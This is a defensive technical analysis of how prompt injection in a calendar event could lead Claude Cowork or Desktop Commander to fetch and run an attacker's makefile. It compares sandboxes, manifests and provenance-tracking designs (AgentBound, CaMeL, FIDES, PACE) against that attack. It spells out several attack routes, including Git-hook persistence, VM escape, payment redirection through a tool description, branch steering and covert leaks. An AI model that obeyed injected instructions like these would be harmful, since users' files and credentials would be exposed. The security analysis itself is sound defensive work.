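Suppose a user has connected Google Calendar and one project folder to Cowork and has no extensions installed. The user asks Claude to check the latest events and take care of them, as in LayerX's demonstration, and one event contains the hostile instructions.

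1. The calendar connector returns the event's text to the part of Cowork that runs on the computer.
2. The model follows the instructions and writes a shell command to fetch the attacker's repository.
3. Cowork sends the command to the virtual machine. If the network filter allows GitHub, the repository arrives there.
4. The model writes another command to run the makefile, and the attacker's commands run inside the virtual machine.

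The prompt injection works as well as it did for LayerX, but the attacker gains much less. The virtual machine doesn't contain the user's browser data or login keys, and a program installed there won't run automatically when Windows or macOS starts.

The attacker's commands could still read the documents in the connected folder and send copies to any address the filter allows. If the virtual machine can write to the folder, the commands could also change or delete the documents. A user who connects a whole home folder rather than one project therefore gives up much of the benefit of isolation.

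Code can also leave the virtual machine in a file. The makefile might change a script in the connected folder, and the user might run that script from an ordinary terminal the next day. Git settings carry the same risk because, as in Cyata's attack, they can contain a command that Git runs when someone stages a file. If hostile text leads Claude to write such settings into a connected project, the command could run on the computer when the user next works with Git. Claude would not need the shell to write them, because Cowork writes files in connected folders directly from the computer.

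### The same attack through an installed tool

If the user has also installed Desktop Commander and permanently allowed its command tool, Claude now has two tools that can run a command when it reads the same event.

If the model picks Desktop Commander, the host passes the call to a server process on the computer. The server fetches the repository and runs the makefile with the rights of the user's account. This happens outside the virtual machine, so the attacker gains as much as in LayerX's test.

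| | Cowork's shell | Desktop Commander |
|---|---|---|
| Where the makefile runs | Linux virtual machine | The user's computer |
| Files it can reach | Those in the virtual machine and connected folders | Everything the user's account can open |
| Network addresses | Those the filter allows | Any the computer can reach |
| Starting programs on the computer | Only indirectly, through a changed file | Yes |

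The outcome depends on which tool the model calls, and the attacker's text can influence that choice. LayerX's event included an instruction to save the repository on the C: drive. A Linux virtual machine has no C: drive, so following the instruction exactly could lead the model to choose the installed tool, Desktop Commander. The model might also choose Desktop Commander if the virtual machine were unavailable and no other tool could run commands.

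Administrators can close this route with the device-level switches for extensions and local servers. Anthropic leaves local servers on by default.

Moving every server into the virtual machine would break many of them. Anthropic's iMessage extension, for example, sends AppleScript to a Mac application, which isn't available in a Linux virtual machine. But a server that only contacts a web service could work there without losing any functionality, so some servers could run inside the virtual machine and others outside it.

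Isolation also makes an attack harder to notice. Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors programs on staff computers for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic warns that this software normally cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and Cowork's activity does not appear in Anthropic's audit logs either. Companies can collect records of this activity through OpenTelemetry, a standard for exporting records of what software does. Anthropic now has a beta setting that installs a company's own EDR sensor for Cowork.

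According to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, researchers reported in July 2026 a way to escape Cowork's local virtual machine and reach files on the host Mac, and Anthropic classified the finding as "informative" without releasing a specific patch.

### What changes when the session runs in the cloud

Cowork can now run tasks on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that existing desktop users can choose between cloud and local sessions when they start a task. In the newer version of Claude, which combines chat and Cowork, tasks run in the cloud and users cannot choose to run them locally.

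If Claude runs the hostile makefile with its built-in shell in a cloud session, the attacker's commands run on Anthropic's machines, so breaking out of the sandbox would not put the attacker on the user's computer. The commands could still damage or leak any files in the session.

The cloud does not remove the route through Desktop Commander. Four capabilities still work through the desktop application, even when the session runs elsewhere:

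- access to local files and folders
- local MCP servers, including those in plugins
- control of the browser through Claude in Chrome
- computer use, in which Claude operates other applications on the screen

A calendar event that Claude reads on Anthropic's servers could therefore still lead to a command on the user's laptop, as long as the desktop application is open and connected. If a task needs only online services, the user can close the application, and the cloud session will continue without access to the computer. A local session doesn't offer that choice because it needs the application to run.

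Attackers can also target the connection between the web and the desktop, as in the Dispatch attack that Weizman described in November 2026. The researchers say Anthropic closed their report as a duplicate of an issue it had already found (The Hacker News, *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code*, 2026).

### Lighter sandboxes

Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, restricts shell commands without a virtual machine. It uses functions built into macOS and Linux to limit where the commands can write and which network addresses they can contact. It has the same gap as Cowork. The sandbox covers the built-in shell and the programs that shell starts, but MCP servers run outside it unless someone sandboxes them separately.

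Another option is to run the code in a container, a group of processes that has its own view of the files and network but shares the operating system's core, or kernel, with everything else on the machine. Containers therefore start faster than virtual machines, but a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape. In 2025, Docker, which makes the most widely used container software, released tools that run MCP servers in containers. In November of that year, Microsoft previewed a version of Windows that would by default isolate the local servers registered with it.

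AgentBound also puts each server in a Docker container, and adds a description of what the server is supposed to need.

### How AgentBound produces a manifest

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that phone apps have to declare permissions but local MCP servers do not. It gives each server a manifest that lists capabilities, such as reading files, contacting the network or running operating-system commands. AgentBound uses this manifest to restrict the server, whereas the host uses an `.mcpb` manifest mainly to launch one.

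The researchers based their list of capabilities on Android's permissions. They found 16 uses of AI agents in 11 papers, matched each use to the permissions it would need, and removed the permissions that make sense only on a phone. They then added capabilities that matter on a desktop, including access to environment variables, where servers often keep passwords and API keys.

Developers could write these manifests themselves, but thousands of existing servers have none, so the researchers had language models write them from the servers' code and documentation. GPT-5-mini produced five drafts for each server, with a reason for every capability, and GPT-5 combined the drafts. The software rejected any capability that was not on the list.

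They tried this on the 300 servers in the PulseMCP directory with the most GitHub stars, of which 296 could be downloaded intact. The generated manifests show how much access popular servers need:

| Capability | Share of 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Contacting the network | 83.1% |
| Reading environment variables | 79.6% |
| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

Running commands appeared in only a small minority. Most of these servers could therefore lose the ability to start programs without anyone missing it.

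Running the models cost $99.25 for the whole experiment. The researchers processed each server twice, once with their own list of capabilities and once with Android's, so each manifest cost about 17 cents.

### How accurate the manifests are

The paper's main accuracy figure, 80.9 per cent, is based on only 21 answers. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and asked whether the manifests were correct. Going by the percentages in the paper, 17 developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 did not reply. The accuracy figure is the 17 acceptances divided by the 21 clear answers. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 60 and 92 per cent, even if the developers who replied were typical.

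Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated versions on 17 capabilities per server. The handwritten and generated manifests agreed in 787 of 816 cases (96.4 per cent). This figure overstates how well the manifests matched, because most servers need only a few capabilities and many of the 17 decisions are easy. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58 per cent) matched completely.

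Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest had left out. Bühler and colleagues report that no developer mentioned a missing capability, so either the developers checked less carefully or the hand-written manifests included capabilities the servers didn't need. Leaving out a needed capability is safer than including an unneeded one, because the server stops working instead of gaining access it shouldn't have. It could still harm security if users respond by switching the sandbox off.

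### How a container enforces the manifest

A manifest says that a server reads files, but not which ones. The user supplies those details when the server starts, and AgentBound's enforcement program, AgentBox, turns them into limits:

1. The host reads the manifest and asks the user to approve particular folders, web addresses and environment variables. A folder can be read-only.
2. AgentBox creates a container with no access to the user's files and adds only what the user approved.
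3. It installs the server's package inside the container.
4. It looks up the network addresses of the approved websites and blocks all other outgoing traffic.

If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBox stops. The server itself needs no changes.

The order of the last two steps leaves a weakness. AgentBox needs an open network to download the package, and packages can run code while they install. A malicious package could send data out during installation, including the contents of approved folders, since Docker attaches folders when it creates a container. Installing the package in a separate container without the user's folders would avoid this.

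### Attacks that AgentBound stopped and missed

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers. Without a sandbox, the theft succeeded. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it. With file access restricted too, it couldn't read the key.

They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections.

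| Result | Servers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 | Switching from Google Maps to an attacker's address; misusing file or shell access |
| Partly stopped | 1 | A combination of several attacks |
| Missed | 5 | Redirecting a cryptocurrency payment; injecting commands into a database the server needs |

The paper counts nine attacks as stopped, apparently including the partial case. A container cannot catch the cryptocurrency attack, in which the tool description of a server for telling the time instructed the model to send payments to a different recipient. The model then called a legitimate payment server, which contacted the service it was allowed to contact and paid the wrong person.

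The researchers conclude that AgentBox stopped every attack that targeted system resources and went beyond the permitted limits. This is nearly true by definition, because an attack that stays within the limits does not count. They also assumed a well-informed user. They wrote the manifests by hand for their own server and for the ten servers in one of the collections, and a tester approved the permissions each time, but an ordinary user might approve more.

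The container slowed the servers only slightly. In the researchers' tests of five servers, it added 89 to 321 milliseconds to start-up on a Mac and 181 to 433 on Debian Linux, excluding the time to download and install packages. Once a server was running, a typical operation took 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Debian, too little to notice when a model takes seconds to answer.

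### A calendar server and a command tool

AgentBound suits some servers much better than others. The Google Calendar connector in LayerX's attack is remote, so a container on the user's computer would not affect it. The table below compares the permissions a local calendar server might have, in the second column, with those of a command tool such as Desktop Commander.

| | Calendar server | Command tool |
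|---|---|---|
| Capabilities in the manifest | Network, environment variables | Network, environment variables, reading, writing and deleting files, running commands |
| Folders approved by the user | None | Those the user wants to work in |
| Addresses approved by the user | Google's calendar service | GitHub, package registries and whatever else a project needs |

The calendar server needs little access, so it can be tightly restricted. If it had a bug like the one in Anthropic's Chrome extension, an attacker's command would run in a container without the user's documents or login keys. If its developer turned dishonest, they could still use the server to misuse the calendar, but not to start a program on the computer.

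Those limits would not stop the calendar attack, however, because the server is supposed to return event text, and the hostile event passes through as ordinary data.

The command tool's manifest is accurate but nearly useless, because it lists almost every permission for a tool meant to do almost anything. Any protection comes from the folders and addresses the user approves. If the user allowed one project folder and GitHub, the tool could still fetch the attacker's repository, which AgentBox cannot distinguish from the developer's own, and run the makefile. The attacker's commands could not reach the user's login keys, but they could alter the project or upload it to another GitHub account. The result would be similar with Cowork's built-in shell.

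Running Desktop Commander in the container is much safer than running the same commands with all the user's rights, and it may be enough for someone who only builds software in one folder. But the tool can then no longer reorganise folders across the computer, open applications or use programs installed outside the container, which is much of what other people want from it. A user who misses these abilities will be tempted to approve the whole home folder and every address, and the container will then protect very little.

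AgentBound also sets permissions per server, so the command tool has the same access whether its instructions came from the user or from a calendar event.

### Apps that start with a browser's permissions

Anthropic has chosen a stricter starting point for another way of installing programs on a user's computer. Claude can build small interactive tools, called artifacts, during a conversation. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic announced a beta that adds an "Install as app" option, after which the artifact opens in its own window like any other program (Anthropic, 2026, *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps*).

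Mynavi News' *Claudeで作ったツールをWindows・Macアプリに 無料プランも対象、ファイル操作も可能* (2026) describes three levels of access:

- By default, an app can do only what it could do in a web browser.
- With app permissions, it can use features such as notifications, keyboard shortcuts and the menu bar.
- With full computer access, it can read, change and delete files and run programs without asking each time.

A desktop extension has roughly the third level as soon as it starts, while an installed artifact has to request it, and many never will. For example, Tom's Guide's *Claude just got a major update* suggests ideas such as a meal planner and a subscription tracker, which could work with a browser's permissions.

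Approval is also narrower than for extensions, which update automatically by default. Kasanmascheff reports in *Claude Now Lets You Install AI-Built Software as Mac and Windows Apps* that a permission covers one version of an app, and Claude asks again after an edit. On personal plans, users can give full access only to apps they made themselves. Organisations on Team and Enterprise plans can also allow it for apps made by colleagues. Full access is off by default on both of these plans, and installation is also off by default on Enterprise.

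These rules have gaps. An app can load code from another website, and that code can change without a new request. Anthropic does not review apps before people install them. Mynavi News adds that an organisation's settings apply only while the user has that organisation selected in Claude, so a company that wants to cover personal accounts on its computers has to set limits on the devices too. The activity records that companies retrieve through the Compliance API include the opening of an app but not its installation, the permissions a user granted or what the app did on the computer.

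The jump to full access is also large. An app that renames photos in one folder needs to change files only in that folder, but no access level is that narrow. The user has to give it access to the whole account or leave it unable to do its job. AgentBound's folder-by-folder approval would fit this case better.

Outside text can also reach these apps. Infobae's *Claude ya permite convertir artefactos en apps* (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's examples, a meeting page that regularly updates from the user's calendar and email. If the app's code only displays that text, a hostile calendar event has no effect. But apps can also send requests to Claude, and another of Anthropic's examples is a terminal with Claude built in. If the user gave an app full access, and the app passed calendar text to Claude and ran the commands Claude returned, it would recreate LayerX's attack in a single program.

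## Tracking where data came from before a tool runs

A host could check where a command came from before passing it on, which a sandbox can't do. The simplest rules of this kind depend only on which abilities an agent has. More precise systems track each piece of text from its source to the command.

### Rules about which abilities to combine

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns users about three abilities that become dangerous when one agent has them all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

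| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Source in the calendar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | A: processing untrustworthy inputs | Calendar connector |
| Access to private data | B: access to sensitive systems or private data | Desktop Commander, and the calendar itself |
| Ability to communicate externally in a way that could help steal data | C: changing state or communicating externally | Desktop Commander |

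A calendar connector combined with a command tool therefore breaks both rules. But the trifecta concerns data theft. Without network access, the command tool would lack the trifecta's third ability, but a hostile calendar event could still make it delete the user's documents. The Rule of Two covers that case because Meta's third property includes changing state.

The host could comply with Meta's rule by showing the model only events from people the user trusts, which removes property A. It could also run commands in a sandbox without private files or logins, which removes B, or ask the user to approve every command, which restricts C. Meta also lets an agent change its set-up during a session if the change blocks the attack. For example, an agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

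Both rules are easy to apply, but they don't account for what the agent does with its abilities. Suppose Claude reads the calendar and later runs the user's own tests in the same session. That breaks the Rule of Two even if nothing in the calendar influenced the test command. Programmers work like this all day, so they would probably stop following the rule. The host can allow the tests and still block the attack only if it tracks where the command came from.

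### How labels combine

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and uses the labels to decide whether to allow an action. Operating-system researchers developed the idea in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents, using two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label marks it as public (L, for "low") or secret (H, for "high").

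When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. The symbol for this operation is ⊔, pronounced "join":

```
Integrity:         T ⊔ T = T     T ⊔ U = U     U ⊔ U = U
Confidentiality:   L ⊔ L = L     L ⊔ H = H     H ⊔ H = H

User's request (T, L) ⊔ stranger's event in a private calendar (U, H) = (U, H)
```

Labels can also name people. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a text that draws on both. An integrity label lists everyone who could have influenced a text, so combining files merges their lists. If Ana and Ben wrote one file, and Ben and Chloe wrote the other, the label on the combined text names all three.

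The host compares the labels with a policy before each tool call. A policy for a command tool could look like this:

```
run_command(text) may run only if
    label(decision to call) ⊔ label(text) = T
```

The model's decision to call the tool needs its own label because hostile text can trigger a harmless-looking command at the wrong moment. A separate confidentiality policy would let a call send data only to people who are already allowed to read it. That policy would limit what an attacker could learn through a prompt injection, though it would not stop the injection itself.

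Language models make the labels hard to apply. The host cannot determine which parts of a conversation shaped the model's output, so it has to treat the output as depending on all of them. A single event from a stranger then makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the command tool stops working until the user starts a new conversation. To avoid this, the host has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

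### CaMeL separates planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed separating the model that plans and calls tools from a "quarantined" model that reads outside text but has no tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's results by name, such as `$email-summary-1`, without receiving their contents.

This protects the plan but not the values in it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker.

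Researchers at Google DeepMind addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, it works as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and no outside data. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
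2. A custom interpreter runs the program step by step.
3. If a step requires understanding outside text, the quarantined model reads the text and returns a value of a required type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records which earlier values went into each new value, where they came from and who may read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, it may send an email to a known address immediately but ask the user about an unfamiliar one.

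The interpreter is ordinary software, so no wording in a calendar event can change its rules. The quarantined model can still make mistakes or follow hostile instructions, but its answer keeps the label of the text it read.

### How FIDES differs

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses a call, sees the result and then chooses the next call. CaMeL's planner instead writes its program before the data is read. FIDES hides only the parts of a result that would make the conversation less trusted. For a calendar event, the model might see the time and the organiser, with a variable name in place of the description.

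The planner can pass the hidden description to another tool without reading it. If the next step depends on the contents, the planner can call `inspect`, which reveals the text and makes the conversation untrusted. It can instead call `query_llm`, which sends the text to an isolated model and can restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list.

In FIDES, a label can include the data's type. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the planner, whereas free text could contain new instructions. A policy can therefore accept a yes-or-no answer but reject free text from the same source. This lets FIDES handle requests such as "If someone has asked for a meeting, add it to my calendar", where the planner needs to know whether there was a request.

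Policies can also set different rules for each argument in a call. For a messaging tool, FIDES can require the recipient to come from a trusted source but allow the message to include text from the web.

### The hostile calendar event, line by line

In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. A CaMeL-style planner that knew only this request might write a made-up program like this:

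```
1  events  = get_latest_events()
2  command = ask_reader("Which command do these events call for?", events)
3  run_command(command)
```

A good planner would probably not write line 2, since the user never mentioned commands. But the labels still work if it does:

| Step | What happens | Integrity label | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user types it | T | None needed |
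| Line 1 | The connector returns the hostile event | Events are U, because outsiders can write them | Reading is allowed |
| Line 2 | The quarantined model follows the event and returns the attacker's command | T ⊔ U = U | It has no tools to misuse |
| Line 3 | The plan calls the command tool | The decision is T and the text is U, so together they are U | The interpreter refuses or asks the user |

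The prompt injection succeeds at line 2, but nothing runs. In FIDES, the event's description would be in a variable labelled U. If the planner passed that variable to the command tool, the policy would stop the call. If the planner inspected it first, the conversation would become untrusted, and the policy would stop any later command.

However, a policy that covers only the command's text can miss untrusted files that the command uses. Suppose the policy lets the agent download files from any address because downloading alone runs nothing. The agent downloads an attacker's repository and then runs `make`. If the user had asked Claude to "build the project", the command's text comes from a trusted source, but the command runs instructions from the attacker's makefile.

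The host therefore has to label files as well as text, and check the files a program will read before starting it. The formal model behind FIDES tracks stored data this way, giving whatever a tool writes the combined label of everything the tool may have read. But a tool like Desktop Commander may read almost any file on the computer, so a strict host would have to mark nearly all of the tool's output as untrusted.

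### A build step in a colleague's invitation

Suppose a colleague, Priya, sends an invitation for Friday that includes the line "Please run make release in the website project before we meet." The user asks the assistant to run the build step from Priya's invitation. The planner writes:

```
1  event = find_event(day="Friday", organiser="Priya")
2  step  = ask_reader("Which build step does this invitation name?", event)
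3  run_command(step, folder="website")
```

The labels are the same as in the attack. The event is U because someone other than the user wrote it, so `step` is also U, and the policy stops line 3. This time the user does want the command to run. The request permits a build step from the invitation, but the user may not know what the invitation contains. The system therefore has to ask at line 3, after it has found the exact command and before it runs it:

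```
Run "make release" in the website folder?
This command came from Priya's invitation for Friday.
```

If the user agrees, the host treats this value as trusted for this call only. Security researchers call this endorsement. The prompt can reliably show where the value came from because the interpreter itself recorded the source. An ordinary approval prompt in Claude Desktop cannot easily do this.

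The user could avoid the prompt by trusting commands from Priya in advance. This works only if the calendar verifies that she is the organiser and prevents other guests from editing the description. Otherwise, the label would have to name every guest. An attacker who took over Priya's account could still send trusted commands.

A closed list of build steps is safer. The user could approve `test`, `build` and `release` beforehand, and the quarantined model would have to choose one of them. A hostile invitation could then trigger a release at a bad time, but it could not introduce a new command.

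Asking for approval still relies on the user reading the prompt. With labels, the user's own commands run without a prompt, so prompts are rarer and more informative. People may read them more carefully, but Willison reports that CaMeL's developers still list user fatigue among its limitations.

### How many tasks the systems complete

Both research teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output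 tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67 per cent, perhaps from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are simple averages of their results for the four environments, without attacks:

| Agent | Policies enforced | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
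|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | No | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent | Yes | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES | No | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES | Yes | 50.0% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks with or without FIDES. FIDES let the agent complete more tasks under those policies, though still far fewer than the unprotected agent. OpenAI's o1 model used the variables better than GPT-4o did, and with o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from about 8 to 16 percentage points.

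The zeros need some qualification. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels marked in advance where hostile text could appear. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policies. The researchers checked the successes by hand and did not count blocked calls, actions that the policies allowed or attacks that only changed text. They also tested a version without the restricted answer types, so the results do not show how well the yes-or-no mechanism works.

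### What the 2026 tests found

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines provenance tracking with a check against the user's request. It looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. It also converts the request into a limited permission and compares each call's effects with that permission. If the user asks for an email to Bob, the permission covers that email even if the agent has read outside text.

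The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks, including two for MCP, MCPTox and MSB. The table gives their results for the model gpt-5.6-luna, with the success rate of the most effective group of attacks:

| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks | 100% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |
| AgentDyn, attacks | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
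| AgentDyn, tasks completed | 74.8% | 0% | 73.6% |
| MCPTox, attacks | 86.9% | Not reported | 2.7% |
| MSB, attacks | 98.8% | Not reported | 3.8% |

Li and colleagues were testing rivals to their own system, and some of their results are odd. They found that 36.1 per cent of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the original finding. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, more attacks succeeded with FIDES than with no defence. The policies or the way the researchers set up the two systems may explain these results.

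CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn is easier to believe. CaMeL writes its plan before the agent has read anything, which is poorly suited to tasks that Narisetty and colleagues describe as harder and more dynamic. It also completed none of the tasks with Qwen-3.8-27B and 3.75 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Li and colleagues also measured what each part of PACE contributed, using Qwen-3.8-27B and a smaller set of cases. With only the path check, task completion fell from 76.8 to 13.6 per cent on AgentDojo and from 66.7 per cent to zero on AgentDyn. This is strong evidence that checking provenance alone blocks too many legitimate calls for everyday work. Comparing each call with the user's request provided most of the security and let many legitimate calls through. The complete system finished only 33.3 per cent of the AgentDyn tasks in this smaller set, although it lost at most three points on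 the full benchmarks.

The mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version of PACE than the one tested. If the user's request appears to permit a call that the path check has blocked, the tested version can restore it. This keeps the agent useful, but misinterpreting the request could let an attack through.

Attackers who know a defence may also succeed more often than a fixed benchmark suggests. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier research on twelve defences based on training, prompting or filtering. Many had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defences beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Checks outside the model had been tested much less in this way.

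The team therefore attacked Progent, which applies fixed rules to tool calls. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to defeat it did no better, at 2.6 per cent. The test used one handwritten attack template and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and did not include CaMeL or FIDES. Li and colleagues tested PACE with an automated search for attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases. The search succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE. With only 30 cases, the true rate with PACE could still be as high as about 11 per cent.

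### Why reviewing an extension beforehand is not enough

Li and colleagues also explain why the check has to happen when the agent makes the call. They describe an email skill (a package of code and written instructions for a model) whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. The instructions in a safe version give the model a fixed template, while those in a malicious version lead it to copy a password into the message.

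The code is identical in both versions. If a reviewer cannot tell them apart from the evidence available, the reviewer cannot safely exempt either one from runtime checks. Directory reviews are still useful because a reviewer who recognises the malicious instructions can reject them. But the reviewer of a calendar connector cannot examine an invitation that a stranger will send next month, while the host can examine the call that results from it.

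### Vague requests and spreading labels

The instruction "Take care of it" is difficult for these systems because the right action depends on text the planner should not read. A CaMeL-style planner could summarise the events for the user without acting on them. With FIDES, the quarantined model could choose from a list of permitted actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. Both approaches prevent the calendar attack, but neither lets the assistant handle whatever an event requires.

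Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have the same problem, because the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment. Once FIDES reads the file, the conversation becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count these as intended failures. The same behaviour would stop LayerX's attack, but it would also frustrate a user with a genuine bill to pay.

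Untrusted labels also spread. A programmer's project contains code and documentation from many strangers. If the agent reads one file from an outside package and then edits the user's code, a strict system marks the edited file as untrusted, and the output of the next test run that reads it becomes untrusted too. After an hour of work, almost everything in the project may be labelled untrusted. In Li and colleagues' AgentDyn records, the path check proposed an intervention for 5,842 of 6,647 calls, or 88 per cent.

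One remedy is to estimate which text influenced the model. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes newer systems that do this in more detail. NeuroTaint follows influence through models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced a sensitive argument. Another remedy is to upgrade a document's label to T if a classifier judges it safe. Costa and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can weaken the guarantees. If a classifier wrongly upgrades a hostile event, the policy will treat the attacker's command as the user's own.

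### Text that misleads without a forbidden call

An attacker may not need a forbidden tool call to cause harm. A hostile event could make the quarantined model return an empty or false summary, which the planner would show to the user. The summary might also include the attacker's instructions, and the user might follow them by hand. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning the agent's answers for suspicious links and instructions before the user sees them, but a scanner can miss carefully worded text.

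Untrusted text can also enter through the user's own messages, because CaMeL and FIDES normally treat everything the user types as trusted. If the user pastes a stranger's "troubleshooting steps" into the chat, the host labels them trusted, and a command based on them passes the check. The host could label pasted text separately, but it would then have to ask users about many commands they had copied on purpose.

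Even a yes-or-no answer can cause harm if the plan attaches a serious action to it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents need plans with many branches because they cannot predict what the screen will show. In a "branch steering" attack, hostile content leads the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan. Protecting the plan from new instructions is not enough to stop this attack, because the agent never leaves the plan.

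Information can also leak through an agent's choices. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that requests a web page as many times as a secret number. No request contains the number, but the website's owner can learn it by counting the requests. FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that a stricter rule would forbid nearly all outside communication once the agent had read anything secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and information flow, warns that such leaks can be efficient when data and control are interchangeable.

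### MCP servers without provenance

All these systems need someone to assign the first label. For their tests, Costa and colleagues wrapped each tool in code that labelled its results. A calendar server can return an event's description as plain text, and MCP does not require the server to identify who wrote each part. The host could mark everything from that server as untrusted, but that would also hide dates and organisers that the calendar service may have verified.

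How the host handles missing labels therefore matters. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES, which they do not identify further, treats unlabeled data as trusted. In the calendar case, that would let a stranger's command through. PACE instead refuses a call if its operation or any argument lacks a definition. That is safer, but a newly installed server would not work until someone had written the definitions.

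The proposals to label data in MCP would reduce this work. As with tool annotations, the host should accept a "trusted" label only from a server it trusts. It could accept an "untrusted" label from any server, because that label only adds restrictions.

The host also cannot see what happens inside a server. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) examines dangerous data flows in MCP servers, in both the requests they receive and the results they return, and calls them "a recurring structural weakness". PACE's guarantees do not cover hidden effects of this kind. For example, a policy might reasonably let the agent open a link from an untrusted page, since people use web search to find links. Before Anthropic fixed a flaw in its Chrome extension, that permitted call could have run a command. To prevent this, the policy would have had to require a trusted source for every link, or the host would have needed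 information about the bug.

Detecting Cyata's Git attack would require labels that stay with files. In the attack, one server writes untrusted text to a settings file, and another later runs an ordinary Git command in the same folder. If the host loses the file's label between the two calls, the second call looks entirely trusted.

### Who would have to apply the check

A user cannot add this protection by installing another extension, because only the host has access to the whole conversation. Similarly, Willison argues that CaMeL and related designs help developers who control a whole application, but not people who combine tools themselves. He advises those people to avoid the trifecta altogether.

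Anthropic would have to build the check into Claude Desktop itself, because the administrator settings it documents do not depend on where a command came from. A first version could record whether the model had read outside text since the user's last message and, if so, require approval for any command that followed. This would not need a full interpreter. Programmers would see many approval prompts, because almost everything they work with includes outside text. An organisation could limit this version to computers where people rarely run commands.
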